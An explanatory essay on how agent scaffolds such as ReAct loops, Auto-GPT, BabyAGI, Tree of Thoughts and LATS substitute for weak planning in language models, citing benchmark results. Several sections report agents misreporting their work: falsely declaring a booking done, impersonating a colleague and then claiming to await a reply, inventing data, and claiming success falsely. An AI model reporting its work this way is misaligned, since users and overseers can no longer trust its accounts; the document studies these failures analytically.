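# Agent scaffolds as a substitute for planning and long-horizon coherence in language models

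## What planning asks of a model and what a scaffold can supply

An agent scaffold is the software around a language model that turns it into an agent, a system that can carry out a task over many steps. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. The scaffold builds the input text (the prompt), runs the actions the model requests, stores notes and checks the work. Many engineers call this software a harness, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) tries to distinguish the two overlapping terms. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent always measures the model and the scaffold together.

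The smallest scaffold is a loop of a few dozen lines of code. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared models under different scaffolds on a public leaderboard. They list the parts of larger scaffolds: tools such as a command line or web search, rules about what stays in the prompt, memory, written instructions for particular kinds of work, calls to other models, voting among several attempts, and steps where the model criticises its own output.

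A scaffold might make up for a model's weakness in native planning or long-horizon coherence. Native planning is a model's own ability to choose and order steps towards a goal without outside structure. Long-horizon coherence means keeping to that goal over many steps, remembering earlier work and repairing mistakes. A model may be weak in either because it is small or old, or because its developers deliberately left planning out of its training. How far can a scaffold make up for this? And when a scaffold raises a model's score, how much of the gain comes from planning rather than from something else, such as better tools or repeated attempts? The strongest models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the weakness is less common than it was in 2023, when open-source programs such as Auto-GPT ran models in a loop on long projects.

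### One bug, step by step

The simplest agent loop is ReAct (short for reasoning and acting), which Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022). The model reasons in words, requests an action, reads the result and repeats. At each step, a ReAct agent chooses from *A* ∪ *L*, where *A* is the set of actions available in the environment and *L* is the set of possible pieces of text. An element of *L*, which Yao and colleagues call a thought, doesn't change the environment. It only adds to the text from which the model produces its next output. The model can use thoughts to break up a goal, track progress or adjust a plan when something goes wrong.

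For example, a user might ask an agent to fix a shop's sales program that crashes whenever a customer has placed no orders. The sequence below follows the loop that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The software first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, the name of the working folder and the user's request. The model responds with a little reasoning and a request to run the program's tests. This response is only text, so the software has to run the tests itself. The result is a division by zero in the function that averages a customer's orders. The software appends this result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The model asks for the file that contains the function, and the software appends that too. The model then writes a correction that returns zero for an empty list, and the software saves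 it to disk.

The next test run shows a new failure, because the invoice page needs a blank there instead of a zero. The model revises its fix and asks to run the tests again. They pass, and the model writes the user a message with no tool request, which the software treats as the end of the job.

The model made every choice in this run, including where to start, which was with the tests. The software gave it the means to act and a full record of the run so far. This makes a plain ReAct loop a useful baseline, since it lets a model act while supplying almost no planning.

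### Five abilities and their substitutes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) separates planning, or deciding what steps to take and in what order, from execution, or carrying them out. Long tasks also require an agent to remember the state of the work, notice errors and know when to stop. A scaffold has parts that can substitute for each of these abilities, though rarely completely.

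To help a model choose steps, a scaffold can supply a task list. Whether the list replaces any of the model's own planning depends on who writes it. In Codex, the model writes the list with a tool called update_plan, and the software stores it. This helps the model remember its plan but adds no planning skill. A list from a person, a fixed procedure or a stronger model does replace some of the model's own planning. In a planner-executor design, one model call writes the plan and other calls carry it out. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes coding teams that keep the plan in a file such as PLAN.md, together with milestones and the commands that check them. It also notes that if the original plan is wrong, storing it carefully does little to help find a better one.

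A model can still fail to carry out a perfect task list. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. At each turn the prompt named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The prompt contained the plan and all the necessary knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of them, the open-weight Qwen3-32B, had a correct total in fewer than half of its runs by the fifteenth turn. A scaffold can supply a tool for this, since a few lines of ordinary code would add the numbers without error. Models that reason before answering need this help far less. In the same study, GPT-5 executed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

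The context window limits a model's memory because it caps how much text the model can take into account at once. The prompt in the bug example grows with every step, and a long job may involve hundreds of steps. When the text passes a threshold, Codex performs compaction, which replaces the older material with a shorter summary so that the same run can continue. A scaffold can also perform a context reset, which starts a fresh run with only a written handover, or it can keep notes in files. These measures address forgetting, but they do less for a model that has the relevant fact in its prompt and fails to use it.

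This last problem appears to be common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and the sample contains only failures, so the figures don't measure how often agents correct their mistakes. They do suggest that a scaffold should have a separate component for noticing errors, called a verifier. A verifier is anything that judges whether a step or result is right, such as a test suite, another program, a second model or the same model asked again.

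In a plain loop, the model decides when to stop by declaring the work done. That declaration can be false, as in Anthropic's example of an agent that reports a flight as booked when the database holds no reservation. A scaffold can keep the run going until the tests pass, and it can cut off a run that has gone on too long. Yao and colleagues limited runs to seven and five steps on their two question sets because they found that more steps did not improve the results. They also saw their model repeat the same thoughts and actions, and a step limit ends those runs too. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that needed information from a colleague named Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was awaiting a reply. A limit on idle turns would have saved money, although it would not have finished the task.

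### How errors compound

If a task has *n* steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability *p* regardless of what came before, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. The chance of success therefore falls to a given level *s* when *n* = ln *s* / ln *p*. For *s* = 0.5, this length is about 69 steps when *p* = 0.99 and about 693 when *p* = 0.999. Cutting the error rate tenfold thus allows a task to be roughly ten times as long with the same chance of success.

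A verifier can produce that cut without any change to the model. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives a formula for a verifier that checks each step. Let *c* be the share of errors that it catches and *r* the share of caught errors that the agent then repairs. Let *f* be the share of correct steps that it wrongly flags, and *b* the share of those false alarms that lead the agent to damage correct work. The new success rate per step is

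*p*′ = *p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*cr*.

If the agent catches and repairs nine errors in ten (*cr* = 0.9) and there are no false alarms, a per-step success rate of 0.99 rises to 0.999. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that a perfect verifier and unlimited fresh attempts at every step eliminate the error, and that the computation required grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

Measured verifiers catch and repair far fewer than nine in ten errors. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten command-line agents that checked their own solutions. The agents detected 61% of wrong solutions and repaired 49% of the errors they detected, which makes *cr* about 0.30. In a company's study of its own spreadsheet agent, Dastidar found a catch rate of about 0.20 and a fix rate of about 0.75, which makes *cr* about 0.15. Both studies scored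 whole solutions rather than single steps, so the table uses their rates only to give a sense of scale.

| Errors caught and repaired | Success per step | Steps at which success falls to 50% | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.990 | 69 | 37% |
| 15% (Dastidar) | 0.9915 | 81 | 43% |
| 30% (Luo and colleagues) | 0.993 | 99 | 50% |
| 90% (assumed) | 0.999 | 693 | 90% |

Even a low false-alarm rate matters, because at *p* = 0.99 there are 99 correct steps for every wrong one. In Luo and colleagues' study, the agents' own checks passed about 90% of correct solutions. If a verifier with these rates checked every step, and more than about 3% of its false alarms led the agent to break something, the agent would do better without the verifier.

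The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, that a repair comes before the error spreads, and that a single error is fatal without a verifier. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) recounts a well-known argument that applies the same calculation to single tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time), and attributes it to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. An error rate of 1% per token would leave a 100-token answer correct only 37% of the time. The paper objects that models write many coherent pages and correct themselves along the way.

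Independence also fails because an early error can make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues planted errors in the record of a model's earlier turns and found that its later accuracy dropped. Larger models showed the same drop, but models that reason before answering did not. Recovery may therefore matter as much as the initial error rate. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a probability model in which a run is clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of all runs last 100 steps without failing. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% do.

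Real tasks do not divide neatly into countable steps, so researchers often measure a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, explains how it estimates this horizon from a curve of success rates against human time. The horizon does not measure how long an agent runs. A thousand separate one-hour problems would not count as a thousand-hour task either, because many workers could solve them in parallel. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its task suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

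Researchers still dispute whether *p*ⁿ describes these data. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. The 80% horizon should then be about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had found it to be a sixth to a quarter as long. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the constant rate and concluded that the risk of failure falls as a task proceeds.

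Zhao (2026) then proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curve cannot establish this. If some tasks are harder than others of the same length, the average risk appears to fall even when the risk within every task is constant or rising. METR's own figures show how much tasks differ. On tasks close to its time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retries and checks can help most on the mixed tasks. Where a model fails every time, more attempts of the same kind are unlikely to help.

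### Measuring what a scaffold adds

Uplift is the change in a model's measured performance when only the scaffold changes, so it always depends on the scaffold chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues point out that their specialised scaffolds would look far more impressive against a baseline without tools. They also found that the same scaffold could help some models and hinder others.

Uplift alone does not show whether a scaffold substitutes for a better model. For that one can use the share of the gap closed:

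(weak model with scaffold − weak model) / (strong model − weak model).

Suppose a weak model solves 40% of a set of tasks, a strong model solves 60%, and the weak model with a new scaffold solves 55%. The scaffold has closed 15 of 20 points, or three quarters of the gap. This share can exceed one, or fall below zero if the scaffold does harm, and it becomes erratic when the two models start close together. It also ignores what the scaffold would do for the strong model. If the strong model rises to 75% with the same scaffold, the weak model is still 20 points behind. On tasks that require actions, "without the scaffold" has to mean with only a plain loop, since a model with no software around it can't act.

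Moreover, a scaffold can raise a model's score without improving its planning. In the bug example, a clearer error message from the tests might let a model succeed without choosing its steps any better than before. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) raises this objection to the ReAct loop, whose early prompts contained worked examples of similar tasks. It attributes the loop's performance on household tasks in a text game to the close resemblance between those examples and the task at hand, not to the interleaved reasoning that was supposed to improve it. Such findings come from ablations, experiments that remove or alter one component and measure what changes. Fu and colleagues add that if a benchmark mostly rewards small local repairs, a higher score in an ablation of planning reveals little about planning over a long task.

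## Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, the task loops of 2023

Auto-GPT and BabyAGI were early attempts to make a language model complete long projects by running it in a loop. Toran Richards released Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023, and Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, published BabyAGI a few days later. In both, a user typed in a goal, and the software repeatedly called a model to break the goal into tasks and carry them out. Some people warned that year that such loops could suddenly turn language models into capable agents. Researchers who tested such agents mostly found that they could finish only simple tasks. The models in those tests are long outdated, but the tests help to distinguish weak planning from poor software.

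### Auto-GPT: a plan and a command every turn

Auto-GPT is a ReAct loop in which the model's replies follow a fixed format. *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023) reproduces the prompt that the software sent to the model that April. The prompt lists the available resources: internet access, long-term memory, file output and helper agents that ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5. The model also has instructions to criticise its own "big-picture behavior constantly" and to finish in as few steps as possible. It has to reply in JSON, a text format that programs can read. Each reply contains a thought, the reasoning behind it, a bulleted long-term plan, a self-criticism, a sentence for the user and one command.

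The rest works as in any ReAct loop, except that the prompt also includes a running summary of past actions. *Decoding Auto-GPT* explains that this summary starts out as "I was created". BestHub's *Understanding AutoGPT* lists commands for running a Python file, sending a tweet and doing nothing. Another command, task_complete, lets the model mark the job as finished.

LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, has its own version of Auto-GPT. In LangChain's *auto gpt* example, the goal is to write a weather report for San Francisco. On the first turn, the model wrote that it had no current weather data, produced a plan to search for some and then write the report, added a reminder to check that the data were accurate, and issued a search command.

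This was a sensible start, but, as with Codex's task list, the model wrote the plan itself. The form required a plan every turn, but did not improve the plan or ensure that the next command followed it.

### BabyAGI: a queue that grows

BabyAGI is a planner-executor design in about a hundred lines of code. It calls the model with three different prompts, which LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* reproduces. The software takes the first task from a queue, uses the execution prompt to have the model perform it, and stores the result in a database. It then sends the task-creation prompt, which contains the objective, the latest result and the unfinished tasks, to get new tasks from the model. Last, it uses the prioritisation prompt to have the model reorder the queue, with the instruction "Do not remove any tasks."

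The guide follows three cycles with the same weather report as the goal. The queue starts with one task, "Make a todo list". The model responds with four items, ending with writing and publishing the report. The other two prompts turn these into a queue of five tasks.

In the second cycle, the model has to gather data on the day's temperatures. It replies that it has done so and gives a range of 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. It has no way to look anything up, so these numbers are invented. The task-creation prompt then produces five more tasks, including research into historical weather patterns and a comparison with the historical average. The queue now holds nine tasks, and writing the report has moved from third place to eighth.

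In the third cycle the model "checks" the current weather and reports 65 degrees and clear skies, with an expected range of 60 to 70 degrees, which contradicts the previous cycle. The run ends there without a weather report because the guide set a limit of three cycles. Without that limit the loop would have continued indefinitely, since the code never tests whether the objective has been met.

The code also explains the contradiction. Before each task, the software retrieves up to five earlier tasks from the database, but it passes on only their names, not their results. In the third cycle, the model therefore received the name of an earlier task that had gathered temperature data, but not the temperatures. Better planning could not have fixed this memory failure. The model invented data because it lacked tools. LangChain's *BabyAGI with Tools* describes the original execution step as "just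 an LLM which made stuff up" and replaces it with an agent that can use tools.

The queue grew partly because the model planned poorly. A better model could have left out historical research, which a short weather report doesn't need. But the prompts also made the queue grow, because they instructed the model to create new tasks after every result and not to delete old ones.

### ARC Evals' twelve tasks

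The most detailed record of how such agents failed is *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), from ARC Evals, the group that later became METR. ARC Evals built four agents on the same general pattern. One used GPT-4 and could only reason and run shell commands. A second GPT-4 agent could also search and browse the web, run Python interactively and delegate work to fresh copies of itself. The other two had similar tools, but one ran on a pre-release version of GPT-4 and the other on Anthropic's Claude 1.3.

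Each of the four agents attempted twelve tasks once. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to retraining a small language model to handle longer texts. The agents completed 9 of the 48 runs and partly completed 3. All four found the password, and some made a phone call through an online service, listed the most-read BBC articles or found an election figure on Wikipedia. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks.

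The agents often produced plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but they failed when something went wrong. Kinniment and colleagues observed that the delegating GPT-4 agent usually divided a task sensibly at the start, but its plans were vague about the difficult parts and it rarely revised them. For one of the four agents, more than half of the failures ended in a repetitive loop. Agents also misdiagnosed errors, for instance by blaming their login details for a bug in their code.

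This kind of repetition is mainly a failure to recover, although the scaffold may have contributed. The plain agent's software deleted the earliest actions when the prompt grew too long, so the model could lose the record of what it had already tried. The researchers also set the models' randomness to zero and thought this might have affected the loops.

Other failures began when one copy of the model handed work to another. One test measured whether an agent could steal a consenting student's login details. The agent asked a helper to research the student but left out the student's university. The helper researched someone else with the same name, and the agent based its email on that research. The scaffold started every helper with an empty record, so the agent had to pass on everything relevant. Kinniment and colleagues found that agents often omitted crucial information, apparently without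 taking into account that the recipient lacked it.

Missing tools don't explain every false report either. One agent had a browser but still invented an answer when it had to identify a company's new employees. A verifier that compared the names with the web pages might have caught this, but none of the four scaffolds had one.

### GAIA and a more favourable benchmark

Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) tested Auto-GPT on *GAIA*, a benchmark of 466 questions with short, checkable answers. Level 1 questions usually take a person no more than five steps and at most one tool. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 questions can take any number of steps and tools. One question asks how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial of acne patients, according to a US government website.

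| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Minutes per Level 1 question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.19 |
| Auto-GPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.65 |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 |

Auto-GPT scored about five percentage points higher than GPT-4 alone on Level 1 and about two points lower on Level 2. Over all 466 questions, the scores amount to about 22 correct answers for Auto-GPT, 20 for GPT-4 alone and 68 for GPT-4 with plugins, add-ons for tasks such as browsing or running code. Auto-GPT also took about forty times as long as GPT-4 alone on Level 1.

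The plugin result reflects human planning as well as better tools, because a researcher chose the plugins that seemed most useful for each question, and choosing tools is part of planning. Mialon and colleagues call the score an "oracle" estimate for that reason. They suspected that Auto-GPT's poor results came from its prompts and settings. Careless use of the program is an unlikely cause, since coauthor Craig Swift was from the AutoGPT project.

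Auto-GPT did better in Yang, Yue and He's *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (2023), which adapted it to WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a description, and ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The paper compared it with imitation learners, small models that other researchers had trained on demonstrations of each task. With GPT-4, Auto-GPT succeeded on 24% of 50 shopping tasks, against 22.7% for the best imitation learner. It succeeded on 48.5% of 134 household games, against 30.6%, even though it was allowed fewer steps.

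These tasks suited Auto-GPT better than GAIA did. Each environment allowed only a small set of actions, and the researchers turned every action into a tool. They found that Auto-GPT performed poorly until they added one to three examples of how to use the tools. Since they did not test GPT-4 in a plainer loop, it's unclear from their results how much Auto-GPT's plans and self-criticism contributed. The difference on the shopping tasks was less than one task in 50.

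### Weak models or crude tools?

One explanation for the failures is that the models of 2023 could not break down a task, judge their progress or recover from errors well enough for a loop to help. Yang and colleagues' comparison of models supports this. With the same loop and tools, GPT-4 won 48.5% of the household games, Claude 8.2% and GPT-3.5 7.5%. GPT-3.5 still had a completion rate of 87%, which suggests that most of its runs ended in a false report of success. Vicuna, an open-weight model, scored zero on both benchmarks. On the shopping tasks, at least, it failed because it could not produce replies in the required format, which is a more basic problem than weak planning.

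Yang and colleagues also tried to supply some of the missing judgement by showing the model suggestions from the imitation learner at each step. With five suggestions per step, GPT-3.5's score on the shopping tasks rose from 12% to 23%, nearly matching the 24% that GPT-4 scored without suggestions. But the imitation learner scored 22.7% on its own, so GPT-3.5 had added almost nothing to its advice. GPT-4 reached 32% with the same help, well above what it or the learner scored alone. In the household games, where the learner often repeated useless actions, one suggestion per step lowered GPT-3.5's score from 7.5% to 3.0% and raised GPT-4's slightly, to 51.5%. Good suggestions could thus replace GPT-3.5's own choices, but GPT-3.5 could not tell when to ignore bad ones.

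The rival explanation is that the tools and prompts were crude. The best evidence for it comes from *MMAC-Copilot* (2024), which lists scores on GAIA's private test set for several scaffolds that all used GPT-4. Auto-GPT averaged 5.0%, Chamomile 14.7% and FRIDAY 24.3%. The scaffolds may have used different versions of GPT-4, but even the newer GPT-4 Turbo scored only 6.7% without a scaffold, so most of the difference between Auto-GPT and FRIDAY must come from the scaffolds.

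Smaller observations support the same conclusion. *AutoGen* (2023), which introduced a framework for conversations between several agents, reports difficulty getting Auto-GPT to follow the instructions for a set of simple browser tasks. Auto-GPT's early code included a step that asked a GPT model to repair malformed JSON. Kinniment and colleagues fixed some mistakes by adding one sentence to the prompt, such as a note that the command for summarising files did not work on web addresses. Their agents also recovered better when error messages were informative. For example, the plain GPT-4 agent read a warning about the permissions on a key file, corrected them and tried again.

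ARC Evals' results allow a rough comparison of the two explanations. The results table does not name the agents, but descriptions of individual runs show which is which. The plain GPT-4 agent completed two tasks and the delegating one completed four. Both extra successes were web lookups (the BBC articles and the election figure), so a browser is a likelier cause than delegation. The plain agent made partial progress on setting up a language model on a rented server, while the delegating agent failed because it delegated poorly. The pre-release GPT-4 completed only one task with nearly the same scaffold as the delegating agent. Further training therefore made at least as much difference as the larger scaffold, though the pre-release model also had a shorter context window, and each figure is based on twelve runs.

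Crude software probably explains most of Auto-GPT's poor result on the easier GAIA questions, because other scaffolds scored far higher with a similar model. It explains much less on longer tasks. FRIDAY still answered only 6% of Level 3 questions, and ARC Evals' agents had the tools for several tasks but abandoned them or repeated themselves. None of these studies isolated the effect of a planning prompt, but a 2026 experiment on GAIA did, by switching planning components on and off in models of different strength.

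### What replaced them

Nakajima's follow-up, BabyCatAGI, corrected the faults visible in the weather example. According to E2B, a company that provides software for AI agents, BabyCatAGI creates its task list only once. It also records which tasks depend on which, so that each task receives the relevant earlier results, and it has a search tool. Nakajima had moved the original BabyAGI to an archive by September 2024, according to the project description on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software.

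Agents such as Codex kept the basic loop, with better tools and stronger models, but a task list no longer drives the whole run as BabyAGI's queue did. Scores on GAIA rose accordingly. The best agent in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) answered 64.8% of GAIA's 165 public questions correctly. The choice of scaffold also mattered less for at least one newer model, since GPT-4.1 scored 50.3% in one scaffold and 49.7% in another. Claude Opus 4's scores in the same two scaffolds still differed by seven points, although the better run used a higher reasoning setting.

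## Tree of Thoughts and later search over actions

The agents of 2023 usually committed to whatever step the model wrote next. A search scaffold instead prompts the model for several possible next steps, scores each one, continues from the best and goes back when a branch fails. Trying steps and undoing them makes up for some of the foresight the model lacks. Search works only if the scores separate promising steps from bad ones and trying a step does no lasting harm.

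### Four numbers that make 24

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to make 24. A solution takes three equations, each of which replaces two numbers with one. At each step, the software prompts GPT-4 to propose possible equations. It then asks GPT-4 three times whether the remaining numbers can still reach 24, with "sure", "maybe" and "impossible" as the allowed answers. The software keeps the five best candidates for the next step.

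With the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, one possible first equation is 4 + 9 = 13. This leaves 10, 13 and 13, which can't be combined to make 24. Another is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. If GPT-4 judges both correctly, the software drops the first and keeps the second. From 4, 4 and 10, the equation 4 + 4 = 8 fails because 8 and 10 can't make 24. But 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24, so the full answer is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9).

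When GPT-4 wrote all three equations in one go, about 60% of its attempts could no longer succeed after the first equation. The results below are for 100 relatively hard puzzles.

| Method (all with GPT-4) | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting, one attempt | 4% |
| Step-by-step prompting, most common of 100 answers | 9% |
| Step-by-step prompting, best of 100 attempts | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one candidate per step | 45% |
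| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five candidates per step | 74% |

The 49% figure counts a puzzle as solved if any of the hundred attempts was right, which assumes a perfect verifier. Repeated attempts alone could therefore explain much of the rise from 4% to 74%. Search still added 25 points. With search, the model generated slightly less text per puzzle than in a hundred separate attempts (about 5,500 tokens against 6,700), but each puzzle cost more ($0.74 against $0.47).

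The 74% may also depend on details of the set-up. *Adaptive Graph of Thoughts* (2025) cites a later test in which Tree of Thoughts with GPT-4 solved only 41% of 100 randomly chosen puzzles, which should have been easier on average. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports 81% for a newer search method that used fewer tokens than Tree of Thoughts. A language model is still not a sensible tool for the puzzle itself, because a short conventional program can try every possible sequence of equations, of which there are at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888.

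In the Game of 24, the software never backtracks, since it carries five alternatives forward. It does backtrack in the paper's test on small crosswords. There the model fills in the most promising word, and the software then prompts the model to check whether each remaining clue still has a possible answer. If one doesn't, the software restores the previous board and tries another word. This search got 60% of words right, against 15.6% for step-by-step prompting. Removing backtracking lowered the figure to 20%.

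When scoring crossword boards, GPT-4 sometimes rejected a correct one because it mistook a rare word such as "agend" for a misspelling. With pruning based on these scores switched off, the search got fewer words right overall, but it came across the solutions to three puzzles that the full version had missed.

### Monte Carlo tree search in LATS

Tree of Thoughts relied entirely on the model's own judgement of its partial solutions. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) introduced LATS, which searches over actions and observes their results. It adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo also used. Each point in the tree is a state (the record of the run so far), and each branch is a possible next action.

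The software starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the next state with the highest value of

UCT(*s*) = *V*(*s*) + *w* √(ln *N*(*p*) / *N*(*s*)).

Here *s* is the candidate state and *p* is the state before it. *V*(*s*) is the current estimate of how well runs through *s* turn out. *N*(*s*) and *N*(*p*) count how often the search has visited each state, and *w* sets the weight on exploration. The first term is larger for branches that have done well so far, and the second is larger for branches that the search has rarely tried.

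Suppose the search has visited *p* ten times, moving on to state A seven times, with an average value of 0.6, and to state B three times, with an average of 0.4. With *w* = 1, A scores 0.6 + 0.57 = 1.17 and B scores 0.4 + 0.88 = 1.28, so the search tries B again despite its lower average. With *w* = 0.5, it would choose A. Zhou and colleagues mostly used *w* = 1, and lowering it to 0.5 reduced LATS's score on question answering from 63% to 55%.

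Once the search reaches the edge of the tree, the model proposes several actions (usually five), and the software runs them and records the results. Each new state gets a score that combines the model's rating of the run with how often the model proposed the same action. The software then follows the highest-scoring actions until the run ends with a reward *r*, and updates every state along the path to a running average:

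*V*(*s*) = (*V*_old(*s*) × (*N*(*s*) − 1) + *r*) / *N*(*s*).

If the run failed, the model also writes a note on what went wrong, which goes into later prompts. This idea comes from Reflexion, an earlier scaffold.

Zhou and colleagues tested LATS on HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. GPT-3.5 answered 32% of 100 questions in a ReAct loop and 63% with LATS. Taking the best of 250 ReAct attempts gave only 42%, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. However, the agent received feedback on whether each answer was correct, which isn't available when a user asks a real question. On 50 WebShop shopping tasks, LATS raised the success rate from 28% to 38%. The best of 30 ReAct attempts reached 32%, three tasks fewer than LATS.

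The highest published scores were on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. LATS raised GPT-3.5 from 56.9% in a ReAct loop to 83.8%, and GPT-4 from 80.1% without a scaffold to 92.7%. Planning contributed little to these gains, which came from repeated attempts and a useful verifier. Each "action" in the search was a complete program, which the software ran against tests the model had written itself.

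HotPotQA is a better test of planning because the agent has to choose a sequence of lookups. LATS scored 63% on it, compared with 42% when a simpler depth-first search replaced its selection rule, 37% without the model's ratings, and 58% without the notes on failed runs. The search procedure and the ratings mattered much more than the notes.

### Web agents that try several clicks

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, applied search to agents that use websites. They tested the agents on WebArena, which has 812 tasks on working copies of sites such as a shop and a forum, and VisualWebArena, which has 910 tasks that also involve images.

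At each page, the software samples 20 replies from the model and takes the five most common actions as branches. GPT-4o judges from the screenshots whether the agent has succeeded (1 point), has not succeeded but is on the right track (0.5) or has failed (0). The page's score is the average of 20 judgements. The software always continues from the most promising page found so far, wherever it lies in the tree. After examining up to 20 pages, to a depth of at most five actions, it commits to the best path.

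With GPT-4o as the agent, search raised the success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena. In one task, the agent had to add two kinds of canned fruit from the same brand to a comparison list. Without search, it added the first, returned to the homepage and failed to complete the task. Search let it abandon the branches that went wrong and find the second product. In this task, search made up for poor coherence as well as poor planning.

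On 200 VisualWebArena tasks, Koh and colleagues also compared tree search with using the same scorer to pick the best of several complete runs. Without either method, the agent succeeded on 24.5% of tasks. Picking the best run raised the rate to about 30%, where it levelled off. Tree search reached 32% with a budget of five pages, which took about as much computation as five complete runs, and 37% with 20 pages. A perfect scorer would have raised this to 43.5%.

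Search used up to 20 times as many model calls. Changing the agent's interface could also achieve more than search did. Koh and colleagues' own comparison lists AgentOccam, which reworked how the agent receives web pages and used no tree search, at 43.1% on WebArena. *WebOperator* (2025) later reported a higher WebArena score with search, 54.6% using GPT-4o, compared with 35.8% and 37.2% for two earlier tree-search agents using the same model.

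### Actions that nobody can undo

Search has to return to an earlier state before it can try another branch. For pure reasoning, the software only has to paste the earlier text back into the prompt. Going back is harder on a website, because the browser's back button can lose typed text or the position on the page. Koh and colleagues' software therefore resets the whole site and repeats every action up to the branching point.

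That works on a test copy, but in a real shop, an agent that explored five ways of completing a purchase might place five orders, and resetting could not unsend an email it had already sent. Picking the best of several complete runs is even riskier, because each run must finish before it can be scored.

One remedy is to forbid irreversible actions during the search, either with fixed rules or with a classifier that recognises them. The search then stops before the steps where a mistake would do the most harm. Another is to simulate the action by having a model predict its result. Zhou and colleagues point out that RAP, an earlier method that does this, works only where the language model can predict the next state accurately. A third is to compare proposed actions before running any of them, as METR's Triframe does one step ahead. The last two remedies make the agent depend on foresight again,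 which search was supposed to replace.

Programming suits search much better, because software can restore the old files and rerun the tests. Fu and colleagues list search as one of four kinds of planning in coding scaffolds.

### How accurate the scorer has to be

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) measured how much search depends on its scorer. They had CodeLlama-13B, a small open-weight model, write database queries and short programs for school mathematics problems. They compared three ways of using a scorer: picking the best of several finished programs (re-ranking), repeatedly revising a finished program, and tree search over partial programs.

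To control the scorer's accuracy, they gave it the right answers and had it reverse the correct score in a fixed share of cases. Tree search consistently did worse than both simpler methods when the scorer was 80% accurate or less, and started to beat them only at about 90%.

Most real models fell short of this. Shown one correct and one incorrect program, CodeLlama-13B scored the correct one higher 49% to 62% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4 Turbo did so about 76% of the time on both sets of database queries and 94% of the time on mathematics. Running the programs and showing the scorer the results improved accuracy substantially, raising GPT-3.5's from 67% to 90% on one of the database sets.

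Even with such help, tree search using the best real scorer answered 67.5% of the questions in that set correctly, against 70.3% for re-ranking. On the other, harder database set, it took 266 seconds per question, against 16 for re-ranking. With a perfect scorer, tree search was more accurate than re-ranking on the first set, at 76.2% against 71.0%.

Chen and colleagues found that when a wrong partial program received a high score, the search tended to stick with it and explore few alternatives. Scoring errors compound in tree search because it relies on good judgements at every step, whereas re-ranking relies on one only at the end.

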